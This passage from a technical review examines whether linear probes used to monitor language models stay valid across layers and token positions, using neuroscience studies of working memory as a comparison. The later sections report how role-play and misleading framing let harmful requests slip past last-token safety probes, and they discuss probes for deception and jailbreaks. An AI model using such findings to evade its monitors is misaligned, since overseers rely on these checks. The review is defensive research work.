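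Whether a code looks stable also depends on the standard used to judge it. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017), in *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, recorded 272 prefrontal neurons while monkeys tracked the direction of a moving cloud of dots. In some trials the dots stayed on the screen, and in others they vanished and the monkey had to remember the direction. From 240 milliseconds after the dots appeared, decoders trained in almost any time window performed above chance in almost every other window, so the code was stable by the standard of above-chance decoding.

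But a monitor needs to do more than beat chance, so it is more useful to compare each decoder with its own performance in the window where it was trained. When Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo did this, they found no statistically significant difference in 70% of the test windows while the dots were visible, but in only 33% when the monkey had to remember them. Even these figures may overstate how stable the code is, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to detect in noisy data.

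The same experiment included something like a change of phase, between visible and remembered dots. Decoders trained on one condition performed far better than chance on the other, but worse than decoders trained and tested on the same condition. A separate decoder could tell the two conditions apart with 91% accuracy. The two conditions evidently shared part of a code.

### Finding a stable subspace

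A code can change while part of it stays the same. Suppose neural activity has two coordinates and a memory takes one of two values. Before some event, the values correspond to the patterns (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Afterwards, they correspond to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A decoder that adds the two coordinates can distinguish the values before the event but not after it, when both patterns add up to zero. A decoder that reads only the first coordinate works both times. The first coordinate is therefore a one-dimensional stable subspace.

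The stable decoder uses only the first coordinate, along which the two patterns are 2 apart, compared with 2.83 in the full space. With equal noise in all directions, it therefore loses 29% of the separation. If the second pair of patterns had been the first pair with the signs swapped, there would have been no stable direction.

*Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (Parthasarathy, Tang et al., 2019) looked for such a subspace in real recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys saw a red square for 300 milliseconds and had to remember its location. After a 1-second delay, a green distractor square appeared somewhere else, followed by another 1-second delay. The monkeys then had to look at where the red square had been.

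Decoders trained on the 256 recorded prefrontal neurons worked within each delay but lost accuracy when tested on the other one. The distractor had changed the code, although the monkeys still remembered the location. The researchers then searched for a projection U that would bring the two delays together:

minimise ‖U(D₁ − D₂)‖ − (β/2)(‖U D₁ᵃᵛ‖ + ‖U D₂ᵃᵛ‖)

D₁ and D₂ contain activity from the last half-second of each delay, with matching columns for the same location. The first term is the distance between the two delays after the projection. Minimising it alone would give a useless solution, in which U is zero and all activity lands on the same point. The second term prevents this by favouring projections that keep the activity spread out, using versions of D₁ and D₂ with the average subtracted. The constant β, set to 0.1, determines the second term's weight. After excluding 12 probable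 duplicates, the researchers summarised the remaining neurons in 58 dimensions, which U reduced to eight.

Within the subspace, a decoder trained in one delay worked about equally well in the other. Restricting the decoder to the subspace reduced accuracy within each delay very little, from 69.8% to 68.3% in the first and from 71.0% to 70.4% in the second. Guessing among the seven locations would give 14%.

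A search through 58 dimensions might find something stable in any data, so Parthasarathy and colleagues repeated it after mismatching the locations between the delays. This time the best subspace contained little information, and its code still changed. They also built a subspace from four locations, and it was stable for the other three. It was also stable while the distractor was on the screen, a period they had not used in the search. The stability did not depend on a few neurons with stable responses, because they found another stable subspace using only neurons whose response to location changed after the distractor.

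However, the subspace failed while the red square was visible and for the first half-second afterwards, and a search found no subspace that covered both the red square's appearance and the second delay. A different method, which used only activity from before the distractor, produced a subspace that was stable until the distractor and then changed. This suggests collecting training data from both sides of any boundary that a probe has to cross, since a direction may be stable within one phase only because nothing has disrupted it yet.

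Part of the change was probably a shift, because the activity for different locations moved between the delays along more nearly parallel paths than in the mismatched data. If the paths had been exactly parallel, the old decoder would have needed only new constant terms. But the neurons that changed their response to location show that the directions changed too.

### Why a code might change

A stable code is easier to read than one that changes over time, but Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* that dynamic coding results from loading information into memory efficiently.

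Simulated networks of 50 neurons had to remember one of six cues by settling into a different self-sustaining pattern for each. The starting pattern was chosen, within a size limit, to make the cue easiest to decode at the end of the delay. In networks with symmetric connections, where any two neurons influence each other equally, the best starting pattern resembled the final one, and the code was stable throughout. Real neurons are unlikely to have such connections. In networks without this restriction, the best starting pattern was nearly at right angles to the final one, and decoders trained early in the delay failed late in the delay, and vice versa.

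An example with two neurons shows why, again with invented numbers. Neuron A keeps whatever activity it has. Neuron B's activity fades, but while it lasts it adds three units to A for every unit B had at the start. The starting pattern of length 1 that produces the most final activity has 0.32 in A and 0.95 in B, and it leaves 3.16 in A. This starting pattern is 72° away from the final pattern, in which only A is active. A decoder that reads A therefore works very well at the end but gets little signal at the start.

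Stroud and colleagues tested whether the angle between the starting and final activity patterns mattered. Forcing the unrestricted networks to start from patterns similar to the final ones made the memories harder to decode, while starting at right angles to them did not. The symmetric networks showed the opposite effect. Stroud and colleagues also report signs of efficient loading in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex.

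This accounts well for a code that changes early and then settles, as in the experiments of Stokes and Spaak. It explains less naturally what Parthasarathy and colleagues saw, where a settled code changed again after a distractor. Their simulation reproduced that change only when the distractor came with an additional input unrelated to the memory. So a code may change for at least two reasons: the way information first arrives, and the later arrival of other input.

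### Letters and speech sounds

Producing language differs from remembering one location because each item follows closely on the last. Zhang and colleagues recorded brain activity from outside the head in 35 skilled typists, using either magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields, or electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages. They could decode a letter from the MEG signals for about 1.1 seconds, although a key press lasts only about a tenth of a second. But a decoder trained at the moment of the key press worked for only 280 milliseconds. For words, the corresponding times were 2.8 seconds and 360 milliseconds.

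Because the signals last much longer than the key presses, they overlap. At some moments, Zhang and colleagues could decode five successive letters at once. Each letter's signal moves through the same sequence of directions, slightly behind the signal for the letter before it. At any instant, a decoder trained at the key press picks up the current letter, and a decoder trained a few hundred milliseconds later picks up an earlier one. If all letters used the same fixed directions, it would be hard to tell which came first.

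A decoder used at the wrong time may therefore return a neighbouring letter, which is worse than simply failing. If language models did something similar, a probe could attribute deception in one sentence to the next sentence.

Zhang and colleagues worked with weak signals. Letter decoding peaked at 8.1 percentage points above chance with MEG and 1.6 with EEG. Sensors outside the head also mix activity from many regions, so information moving between regions would look just like a code changing within one region.

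Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, could separate the two using recordings from eight grids of electrodes, each 3.2 millimetres wide. The grids were in the brains of two people whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left unable to speak intelligibly. The participants attempted about 20,000 sentences. All eight grids showed the diagonal pattern, so a code can change within a tiny patch of brain. The code changed more slowly than in the typists. On average, a decoder for a speech sound worked for about 1 second, and a decoder for a word worked for about 2.5 seconds.

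### How far the comparison with language models goes

These experiments provide a method and some hypotheses, but they do not show how language models behave. The results do not always carry over even between monkeys and humans. Curtis and Sprague point out that imaging studies of simple location memory have found persistent activity in other parts of the human brain, but not in the counterpart of the monkey's prefrontal region.

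Studies of brains and of language models share the premise that many units carry information together and that a linear readout can recover it. But the experimenter builds the readout, and the brain or model may not use it. Parthasarathy and colleagues showed that another brain region could use their stable subspace, not that any region does, and they note that current stimulation methods can't settle the question. In a language model, researchers can change an activation along a chosen direction and measure the effect on the output.

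A transformer's weights also give some reason to expect stable codes across positions. Each layer applies the same weights to every token, so if a concept has the same direction at all positions, those weights can use it everywhere. This argument doesn't apply across layers, because each layer has its own weights. However, the residual stream might keep a direction stable across layers, since each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it.

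Time in the brain corresponds to both layers and token positions in a transformer. Over time, a brain processes what it has already seen while receiving new input. In a transformer, processing runs through the layers and new input arrives along the token positions. The early change from a visual signal to a memory seems closer to a change between layers, and the delay closer to a run of later tokens. A single time-by-time matrix therefore becomes at least two, one for layers at a fixed position and one for positions at a fixed layer. Testing every site against every other would be impractical, since 80,000 sites would give 6.4 billion cells.

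Brains and transformers differ most in how they keep the past available. A brain has to carry a memory forward from moment to moment, whereas a transformer's attention can return to the stored results of any earlier token. A fact may therefore be absent from the current activation and still affect the next word. In the closest parallel from neuroscience, *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) proposes that temporary changes in the connections between neurons can hold a memory with little or no ongoing activity. When monkeys performed a second task during the memory delay, memory-specific activity disappeared, even in trials where they later answered correctly, and returned after the second task.

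Stokes suggests finding such hidden memories by giving the network a neutral stimulus, like a sonar ping, and reading the response. One could try the same with a language model by inserting a neutral question and probing the tokens after it. If the probe then detected information it had missed before, that information must already have been available through attention.

Neuroscientists can also align their trials by the moment the cue appears. In Spaak's second experiment the delay varied, so aligning trials by the eye movement combined moments at different times after the cue. Only a code that was stable over time could still be detected. Ordinary text has no such cue, so the fiftieth token of one response may have little in common with the fiftieth of another, and averaging over them could make a clear but changing code look weak.

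Gadonneix and colleagues liken the changing code for speech to positional embeddings, which give a transformer the order of its tokens. The analogy is imperfect because positional embeddings alone don't change the direction a probe should use. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's vector, which shifts a probe's scores but doesn't rotate that direction. Most current models use rotations instead, but they rotate only the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens, not the residual stream. Later layers could still learn directions that depend on position.

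There is direct evidence that the overall statistics of activations change along a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that a popular interpretability tool wrongly assumes otherwise. The tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training includes a penalty for every direction in use, added up token by token. Interpreted as a probability, a sum of penalties becomes a product with one factor per token:

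exp(−(R₁ + R₂ + … )) = exp(−R₁) × exp(−R₂) × …

Such a product means that the features at different tokens are independent and have the same distribution. Neither was true in the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position, and 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance.

Their proof is about sparse autoencoders, not linear probes. Linear probes rely on a narrower assumption, that one set of weights and one constant suit all tokens. The additional dimensions harm a probe only if they affect its scores, and measurements of whole activations can't show whether they do.

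Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, come closer to the question of direction. They took the average dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart:

c(τ) = average of x(T − τ) · x(T)

Here the activations are centred and rescaled, and τ is the distance in tokens. A persistent concept adds to the dot product only if the model encodes it along similar directions at both positions. In Gemma 2 9B, the dot product fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Probes for lasting properties, such as an intention that governs a whole response, might therefore transfer better between positions in deeper layers. This is only a hypothesis, because the dot product sums over everything the model encodes, and something like the topic could account for most of it.

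Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a small transformer on artificial sequences in which a hidden variable generated each pair of tokens. In the first layer, the activation at the second token of a pair encoded the hidden variable, while the activation at the first token encoded only that token. A probe for the variable could therefore work at most at every second position. Its transfer matrix would show regular gaps rather than a square or a diagonal band, because the information is missing at the first token of each pair, not because the direction changes.

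*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), which concerns Greek syntax rather than safety, also applies the neuroscientists' design to layers. It trains one probe on features pooled from layers 20 to 31 and tests it on each of layers 0 to 19. The paper calls this design "GAT-style", presumably after generalisation across time. The design can show whether a late format is already present in earlier layers. But pooling favours directions shared by the late layers, much as the search by Parthasarathy and colleagues favoured directions common to both delays. The pooled probe may therefore work throughout layers 20 to 31 even if a probe trained on layer 20 alone would fail at layer 31. Only a matrix with a separate row for each layer can reveal this difference.

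## Transfer between layers

A model has few enough layers that researchers can fill in a complete transfer matrix for one token position, but they have done this for only a handful of properties. The way a transformer builds up the residual stream gives some idea of what such a matrix should look like.

### What each layer changes

Let d(l) be the average activation of the positive examples at layer l minus that of the negative ones. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so this difference also changes by addition:

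d(l) = d(l − 1) + u(l)

Here u(l) is the difference between what layer l adds for one class and what it adds for the other. If u(l) is short compared with d, layer l hardly turns the direction. Suppose d starts with length 4, and every layer adds a difference of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The first layer then turns the direction by 14°, but 48 layers together turn it by 60°.

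This does less harm than a 60° rotation usually would. The original 4 units of separation still lie along the early probe's direction, so if the spread stays at 1, the early probe has a separation D of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998 at the late layer. A native probe there would have a D of 8 because it also uses what the later layers added. At the early layer, the late probe has a D of only 2 and an AUROC of 0.921. Each transferred probe has half the separation of the native one, but the raw D and AUROC values make transfer look much better towards deeper layers.

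A layer can also erase what is already in the residual stream by writing its opposite. It can add unrelated material along the probe direction, which increases the spread of the probe's scores. If activations grow with depth, a threshold set at an earlier layer no longer fits.

Some evidence suggests that neighbouring layers are alike. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared activations at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens and found them more similar in larger models. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual stream features stayed relatively unchanged across layers. But whole activations can be similar because they share a large component, so their similarity doesn't establish that d keeps its direction. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) also warns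 that the organisation of the stream might change slowly over many layers, in which case similar directions would no longer imply similar meanings.

### Two transfer matrices

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) published an early set of cross-layer accuracy matrices in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They trained probes on the last token of a prompt to predict whether the prompt would get past a model's safety training, and tested each probe on every layer of the same model. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell smoothly as the distance between the training and test layers grew. Probes transferred better to deeper layers than to earlier ones.

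The additive example predicts this asymmetry, which doesn't necessarily mean that transfer to deeper layers loses less accuracy. Native accuracy also rose with depth, and the matrices show raw accuracy rather than accuracy relative to the native probe. Accuracy falls when scores shift, so a new threshold might remove part of the smooth decline.

Kirch and colleagues also tried a small non-linear probe with one hidden layer of eight units, and more of its transfers exceeded 80% accuracy than the linear probe's did. This count is a rough measure of transfer, since a slightly better probe can raise many transfers above 80% at once.

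Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a much sharper pattern in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to estimate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, meaning how strongly the model prefers that task. They trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the activation at the token that closes the user's turn. They measured performance as the correlation, r, between predicted and actual utilities on held-out tasks.

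Native probes reached about 0.6 as early as layer 2, improved smoothly to a plateau of about 0.83 between layers 26 and 35, and declined slowly after that. From about layer 26 on, a probe trained at any layer predicted almost as well at any other layer in that range as that layer's native probe. Probes transferred poorly between early and late layers in both directions.

The weight vectors had a similar structure. Any two probes from layers 29 to 59 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and adjacent ones among the 20 sampled layers had a similarity of at least 0.8. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly orthogonal to the late ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model also had a late block of interchangeable probes, although it had only eight layers.

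The late block is encouraging for anyone choosing a layer, but correlation, like AUROC, can't show whether a threshold would carry over from layer 30 to layer 50. Safety probes also don't usually target preference, and the same direction gives high scores to different things when the model plays a different character.

### Do directions turn and then settle?

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, seems to contradict the idea of a stable direction. The survey covers 493 combinations of 29 base models and 17 concepts, including deception, authorisation and threat severity. For each combination, Henry calculated the difference of means at every layer from about 250 pairs of sentences, then divided the model's depth into zones. Each zone surrounds a peak in how well the concept separates the two classes, with boundaries at the low points between peaks.

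The concept's direction at the start of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with its direction at the end, an angle of 73°. The average was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 for 15.4%.

Sampling error does not explain most of this. Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. In an eighth, Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was only 0.760. These comparisons used the layer where the classes separate best. Estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier, which would exaggerate the turn.

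Henry's results and those of Gilg and colleagues conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies compare different ranges of layers. Together, Henry's zones cover the model's full depth, and in 113 of the 493 combinations a single zone runs from the first layer to the last. Comparing Gilg's probes from layers 2 and 59 would also give a cosine near zero. Wider zones had lower cosines (correlation −0.53), so the average cosine of 0.285 depends partly on how finely the method divides the model.

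Both results would make sense if directions turn while a concept forms and then settle. Henry's survey is good evidence that they turn, but not that they settle. For the 598 zones that end before the last layer, the average cosine between the direction at the end of the zone and the direction one layer later was 0.828, which is a turn of 34°. If every later layer turned the direction by the same angle, each time in a new direction, the cosine would fall to about 0.15 after ten layers. On the same assumption, keeping a cosine of 0.5 over 30 layers, as Gilg's late probes did, requires an average cosine of about 0.98 between adjacent layers. Henry did not compare the settled directions with those at the output, so the survey can't show how many layers they last.

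Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, provide better evidence that probe directions settle in later layers, though only for truth. They trained truth probes at every layer of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and compared the directions from all pairs of layers. For simple factual statements, the directions differed from one another in the early layers and became much more alike in the late layers, after a sharp transition in the middle of the model. The pattern was weaker for arithmetic and counting statements, so settling seems to depend on the task, at least within the depth of this model.

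Poulis and colleagues also found a reason the direction changes. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But at layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

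One truth-related direction reverses its meaning under negation, while a more general one means "true" in both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in deeper layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. Perhaps the early layers mainly encode whether a city and a country belong together, without yet accounting for the word "not".

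If so, describing the change as a rotation is a little misleading, because the layer 7 and layer 20 probes detect different features that happen to agree on the training data. Similarly, an early-layer probe for harmful requests might respond to alarming words before the model has computed what they mean in context. This is a guess, but it would explain how a probe could score well at an early layer and fail at a later one even if no feature's direction had changed between them.

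### Why cosine and transfer disagree

With a cosine of 0.285, transfer would reduce the AUROC only to 0.79 if activations spread equally in all directions and the native separation were 4. Real activations don't spread equally, so the actual loss could be much smaller or larger.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine. For two probe directions a and b, and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data, they calculate

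weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6, so they point in largely opposite directions. Their scores still correlate at 0.92 because the first coordinate dominates both. Conversely, probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores are uncorrelated.

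Ying and colleagues compared the two measures on Llama-3.3-70B, using probes for several types of truth and lying. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 coordinates, but fewer than 100 dimensions held most of their variance. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions with almost no effect on their scores.

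They compared datasets at a single layer. The same algebra applies between layers if Σ comes from the layer where both probes are tested, but Henry's survey reports only ordinary cosines. It therefore measures how the geometry changes but doesn't show how many probes would fail.

### Choosing a layer

Developers usually pick a layer by training a probe at each one and comparing the results. On a set of true and false statements, Wu and Wei found that the best single layer was 64% to 80% of the way up the model for every size of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labelled examples, using that layer instead of the last one reduced the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085.

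The best depth for a probe varies with the task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic did so much later, presumably because the model has to calculate the answer before it can judge the statement. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, probes for the type of a Greek sentence did best in the middle layers and declined towards chance in the final ones. Stable directions across a block of late layers therefore don't guarantee that a late layer still holds a particular property.

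The choice of layer can be unstable even for one property and one dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* repeated its layer selection eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 27 to 45 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, possibly because many layers perform almost equally well and small changes in the data are enough to change which ranks first. That would fit the results of Natarajan and colleagues, who found that layer had little effect on their deception probes. They tested layers 20, 25 and 31 of a 42-layer model, all between about half and three quarters of the way up.

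Henry tested a more principled rule of waiting until the end of a zone, where the direction is supposed to have settled. The test removed the concept's direction from the activations at the chosen layers and measured how much the two classes still differed at the last layer. Removing it just after each zone worked better than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. But the layer after a zone is deeper than the peak, and intervening later leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the difference. When Henry compared the layer after each zone with other layers at a similar depth, it did better in only 263 cases, which is close to chance, so Henry attributes the original advantage to depth.

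A probe can also read activations at different points within a layer. Most current models normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward block, which rescales every activation to a standard size. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested eight points within each layer of nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages and averaged the activations over all tokens of the text.

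Probing the residual stream 60% of the way through the layers, instead of after the last layer, changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Probing the normalised input to the feed-forward block at the same depth improved accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. This location achieved 86% of the gain available from the best location for each model, while choosing the best residual-stream layer achieved only 39%.

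These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the location after seeing the test results of the same nine models. None of the tasks was safety monitoring. Still, nearly all probes in this field read the residual stream, and trying the normalised version takes very little work. Normalisation might also make thresholds carry over better between layers, since it removes differences in activation size. Odonnat and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained a new probe at every location.

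### Evidence that persists across layers

A probe on a single layer could miss patterns that appear only across layers, such as a prompt that looks harmless in early layers and increasingly harmful in later ones. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, looked for such patterns in nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They scored the last token of safe and unsafe prompts at every layer, using three kinds of readout: distance to the class averages, distance to similar training examples, and logistic regression.

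Their probe, Geometry-Lite, summarises these profiles in 39 numbers and feeds them to a small classifier. Some describe position, meaning how far the prompt lies on the unsafe side and at how many layers. Others describe movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next, or the overall shape of the profile, such as the first layer at which it crosses the boundary.

| Summaries used | AUROC |
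|---|---|
| Position only | 0.954 |
| Movement only | 0.900 |
| Shape only | 0.851 |
| All three | 0.955 |

Movement and shape features add almost nothing once the classifier has the position features. Unsafe prompts are recognisable mostly because they score as unsafe at many layers, not because of how their scores change from layer to layer. The best single layer already had an AUROC of 0.941, though combining layers helped more at low false positive rates.

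Geometry-Lite fits a separate readout to each layer's activations, so persistent evidence across layers does not show that the direction is stable. A prompt could stay on the unsafe side at every layer even if the direction separating safe from unsafe changed completely from layer to layer. Persistent evidence means a developer can expect probes fitted to their own layers to work at many depths, but it does not show that a single probe would work at all of them.

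Sim and Park also tested how well the readouts work on new data by training on six benchmarks and testing on a seventh. They looked separately at the three hardest benchmarks, which contain real user prompts and human judgements. For these three, the average separation achieved by logistic regression fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the new one. The difference of means, a simpler method, fell only from 1.06 to 0.95, so it was much worse than logistic regression on the training benchmarks but slightly better on the new one.

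This favours the difference of means for a probe that will be used outside its training distribution, but only for concepts whose classes it separates well to begin with. When Henry compared the two methods on held-out examples from the same distribution, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998 and the difference of means 0.965. The largest gaps were in a few concepts, including deception, threat severity and authorisation.

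### What a single-layer probe can assume

A probe trained in the upper half of a large model will probably work on neighbouring layers, and perhaps across a range of 20 or 30 layers. The evidence for the longer range is thin, since it comes mainly from work on preferences in one model. There is more reason to doubt a probe from an early layer, even if it scores perfectly on its own test set, because the results on negated statements show that such a score can be completely misleading. There is hardly any evidence on whether thresholds transfer between layers.

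A probe may still read a property at layers where the model no longer uses it. In a model choosing between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues replaced the activation at the end of the user's turn with the one from a run that presented the tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time. At layer 35 the effect almost disappeared, although probes could still read the preference well beyond that layer. Adding the probe direction to the task tokens worked best at layer 23, several layers before the probe was most accurate. A monitor that only reads activations can use the later layers, but a developer who also wants to change the model's behaviour may have to intervene earlier.

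Monitoring rarely requires transferring a probe between layers. A single pass through the model yields activations at every layer, so the same labelled texts can be used to train a probe for any of them. The cross-layer matrix is mainly useful for checking whether nearby layers represent what the probe detects in a similar way. Transfer between token positions is harder to avoid, because monitoring a whole text means applying the same weights to tokens that no one has labelled.

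## Transfer between positions in a prompt

A monitor that checks requests before the model answers usually reads one activation per layer, at the last token of the prompt. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes there, as did Sim and Park. The last token is the only one that can attend to the whole prompt. It is also convenient because chat prompts end with fixed template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's, so activations at the last token differ only because of what came before.

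The last token can attend to the whole prompt, but its activation doesn't necessarily encode everything in it. The model uses this activation to predict the first word of its response, so training mainly favors storing information there that helps with that prediction. Information needed only later can stay at earlier tokens, where later tokens can attend to it. A probe at the last token works only if the model encodes the relevant property there, along a similar direction for every kind of prompt.

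### Harmful requests inside misleading framing

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes on harmful requests placed inside other text, such as role-play or misleading instructions. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, which uses a probe on the last prompt token to decide whether to switch on a second component that makes the model refuse. Each probe reduces the activation to 64 weighted sums and classifies the prompt from those. The training data contained only plain harmful and harmless requests.

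Doda tested the probes on new harmful requests, first plain and then inside framing, and on harmless prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Framed harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The plain and framed prompts contain the same requests, so the framing must have caused the drop of 8 to 31 percentage points. The probes also caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so they can handle unfamiliar requests. In SafeSwitch, the refusal component does not switch on when the probe misses a harmful request.

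Lowering the threshold would catch more framed requests, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts. Making the probes wider doesn't reliably help either. Increasing the number of weighted sums from 64 to 1,024 raised detection of framed requests from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. This comparison is informative only if the probe has a nonlinearity after the weighted sums, because otherwise it is equivalent to a single weighted sum, whatever its width.

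### High scores at earlier tokens

Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. An exact token search found the original request in 279 of the 696 missed prompts, or 35% to 55% depending on the model. In all 279, the probe fired somewhere within the request. The highest score within the request averaged between 0.946 and 0.998, while the score at the prompt's last token averaged 0.12 to 0.17. Plain harmful requests scored high both within the request and at the last token.

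Doda concludes that the failure depends on token position, because the probe can detect the request at the request's own tokens but not at the end of the prompt. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every framed harmful prompt, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

That second result undermines the first, because the score for the request's tokens is itself a maximum over many tokens. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998 for both the missed harmful prompts and the harmless XSTest prompts. The final score averaged 0.174 for the missed harmful prompts and 0.229 for the harmless ones. A high score followed by a collapse is therefore just as typical of harmless prompts. Doda acknowledges that high scores at intermediate tokens are unreliable on their own, but still treats the collapse as characteristic of missed prompts.

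A fairer test would compare the probe's scores on the request's tokens with its scores on equally long stretches of harmless text, ideally from the framing around the request. If the harmless stretches score just as high, the request's score is not evidence that the probe detects harm.

The high scores on harmless text seem to come from a shift in the probe's scores. The probe's constant suits a template token at the end of the prompt, and activations at ordinary words may lie in a different region. The probe might still rank harmful words above harmless ones, in which case a separate threshold for earlier tokens would help. Doda reports no AUROC for those tokens, so it is unclear whether the ranking holds.

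### How much of a direction the probe can see

Doda also looked for a geometric explanation of the misses. A probe that starts with 64 weighted sums responds only to the part of an activation that lies in the space spanned by the 64 weight vectors. For any direction d, one can calculate the share of its squared length in that space:

visible share = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Π is the projection onto the space that the probe reads. If d is (0.2, 0.98) and the probe reads only the first coordinate, the visible share is 4%.

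The direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed prompt had a visible share of 2.4% to 3.5%. That is only slightly above the average for a random direction, which is 64/4,096, or 1.6%, because activations in these models have 4,096 coordinates. The direction from harmless to harmful training prompts, which the probe had learned to detect, had a visible share of 9.0% to 12.6%.

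The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests even though they picked up at most an eighth of the direction in question, so a small share doesn't by itself prevent detection. The spread of activations also matters, as it does for the cosines between layers.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. Doda defined the missed prompts as those to which the probe gave low scores, as it does to harmless prompts. Such prompts will tend to differ from harmless ones in ways that the probe doesn't detect, regardless of the framing's effect. Doda also found that the difference between caught and missed prompts resembles the plain harmful direction within the visible space, with cosines of 0.68 to 0.78. This result has the same problem, because the probe used that space to sort the prompts. The difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the same framing would be a better direction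 to test.

### A model of the whole sequence

Doda's last experiment replaced the probe with a model of how activations develop over the user's message. It first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful and one to harmless plain prompts. A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each with its own typical activations and its own probabilities of what comes next. The score of a new message compares how well the two models explain it:

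s = (1/T) × [log p(z₁, …, z_T | harmful) − log p(z₁, …, z_T | harmless)]

T is the number of tokens, and z is the reduced activation at each token. Because the score is an average, a single odd token has little influence. If one token in a 60-token message contributes 3 to the difference in brackets, it raises the score by only 0.05. If the score were a maximum instead, it could depend on that token alone.

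The sequence model caught 97% to 98% of the framed harmful prompts. It caught 236 of the probe's 250 misses on Llama (94%), 106 of 118 on Mistral (90%) and 310 of 328 on OLMo3 (95%). It flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, far fewer than the probe did. Doda set the sequence model's threshold using only plain training prompts.

These results don't establish that the sequence model detects harmful requests, because Doda never tested harmless requests inside the same framing. A detector that responded to the framing itself would do equally well here, but would be useless for anyone who writes fiction or long instructions. Length could also affect the scores, since framing makes prompts longer. Doda found correlations of −0.03 to 0.48 between length and score within each set of prompts, but these reveal little about the effect of the difference in length between the sets.

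Even if the sequence model detects harm, token order may not be the reason. The model also reads different tokens than the probe does, and it was trained on activations at those tokens. An ordinary linear probe trained on the average activation of the user's message would have both advantages and might perform as well. Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool, not as a monitor for deployment.

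### The missing native probe

Framing could defeat a last-token probe by preventing the model from copying the request's harmfulness to the last token, by changing the direction that encodes it there, or by lowering all of the probe's scores. A complete reversal is unlikely, since the probes still detected most framed requests.

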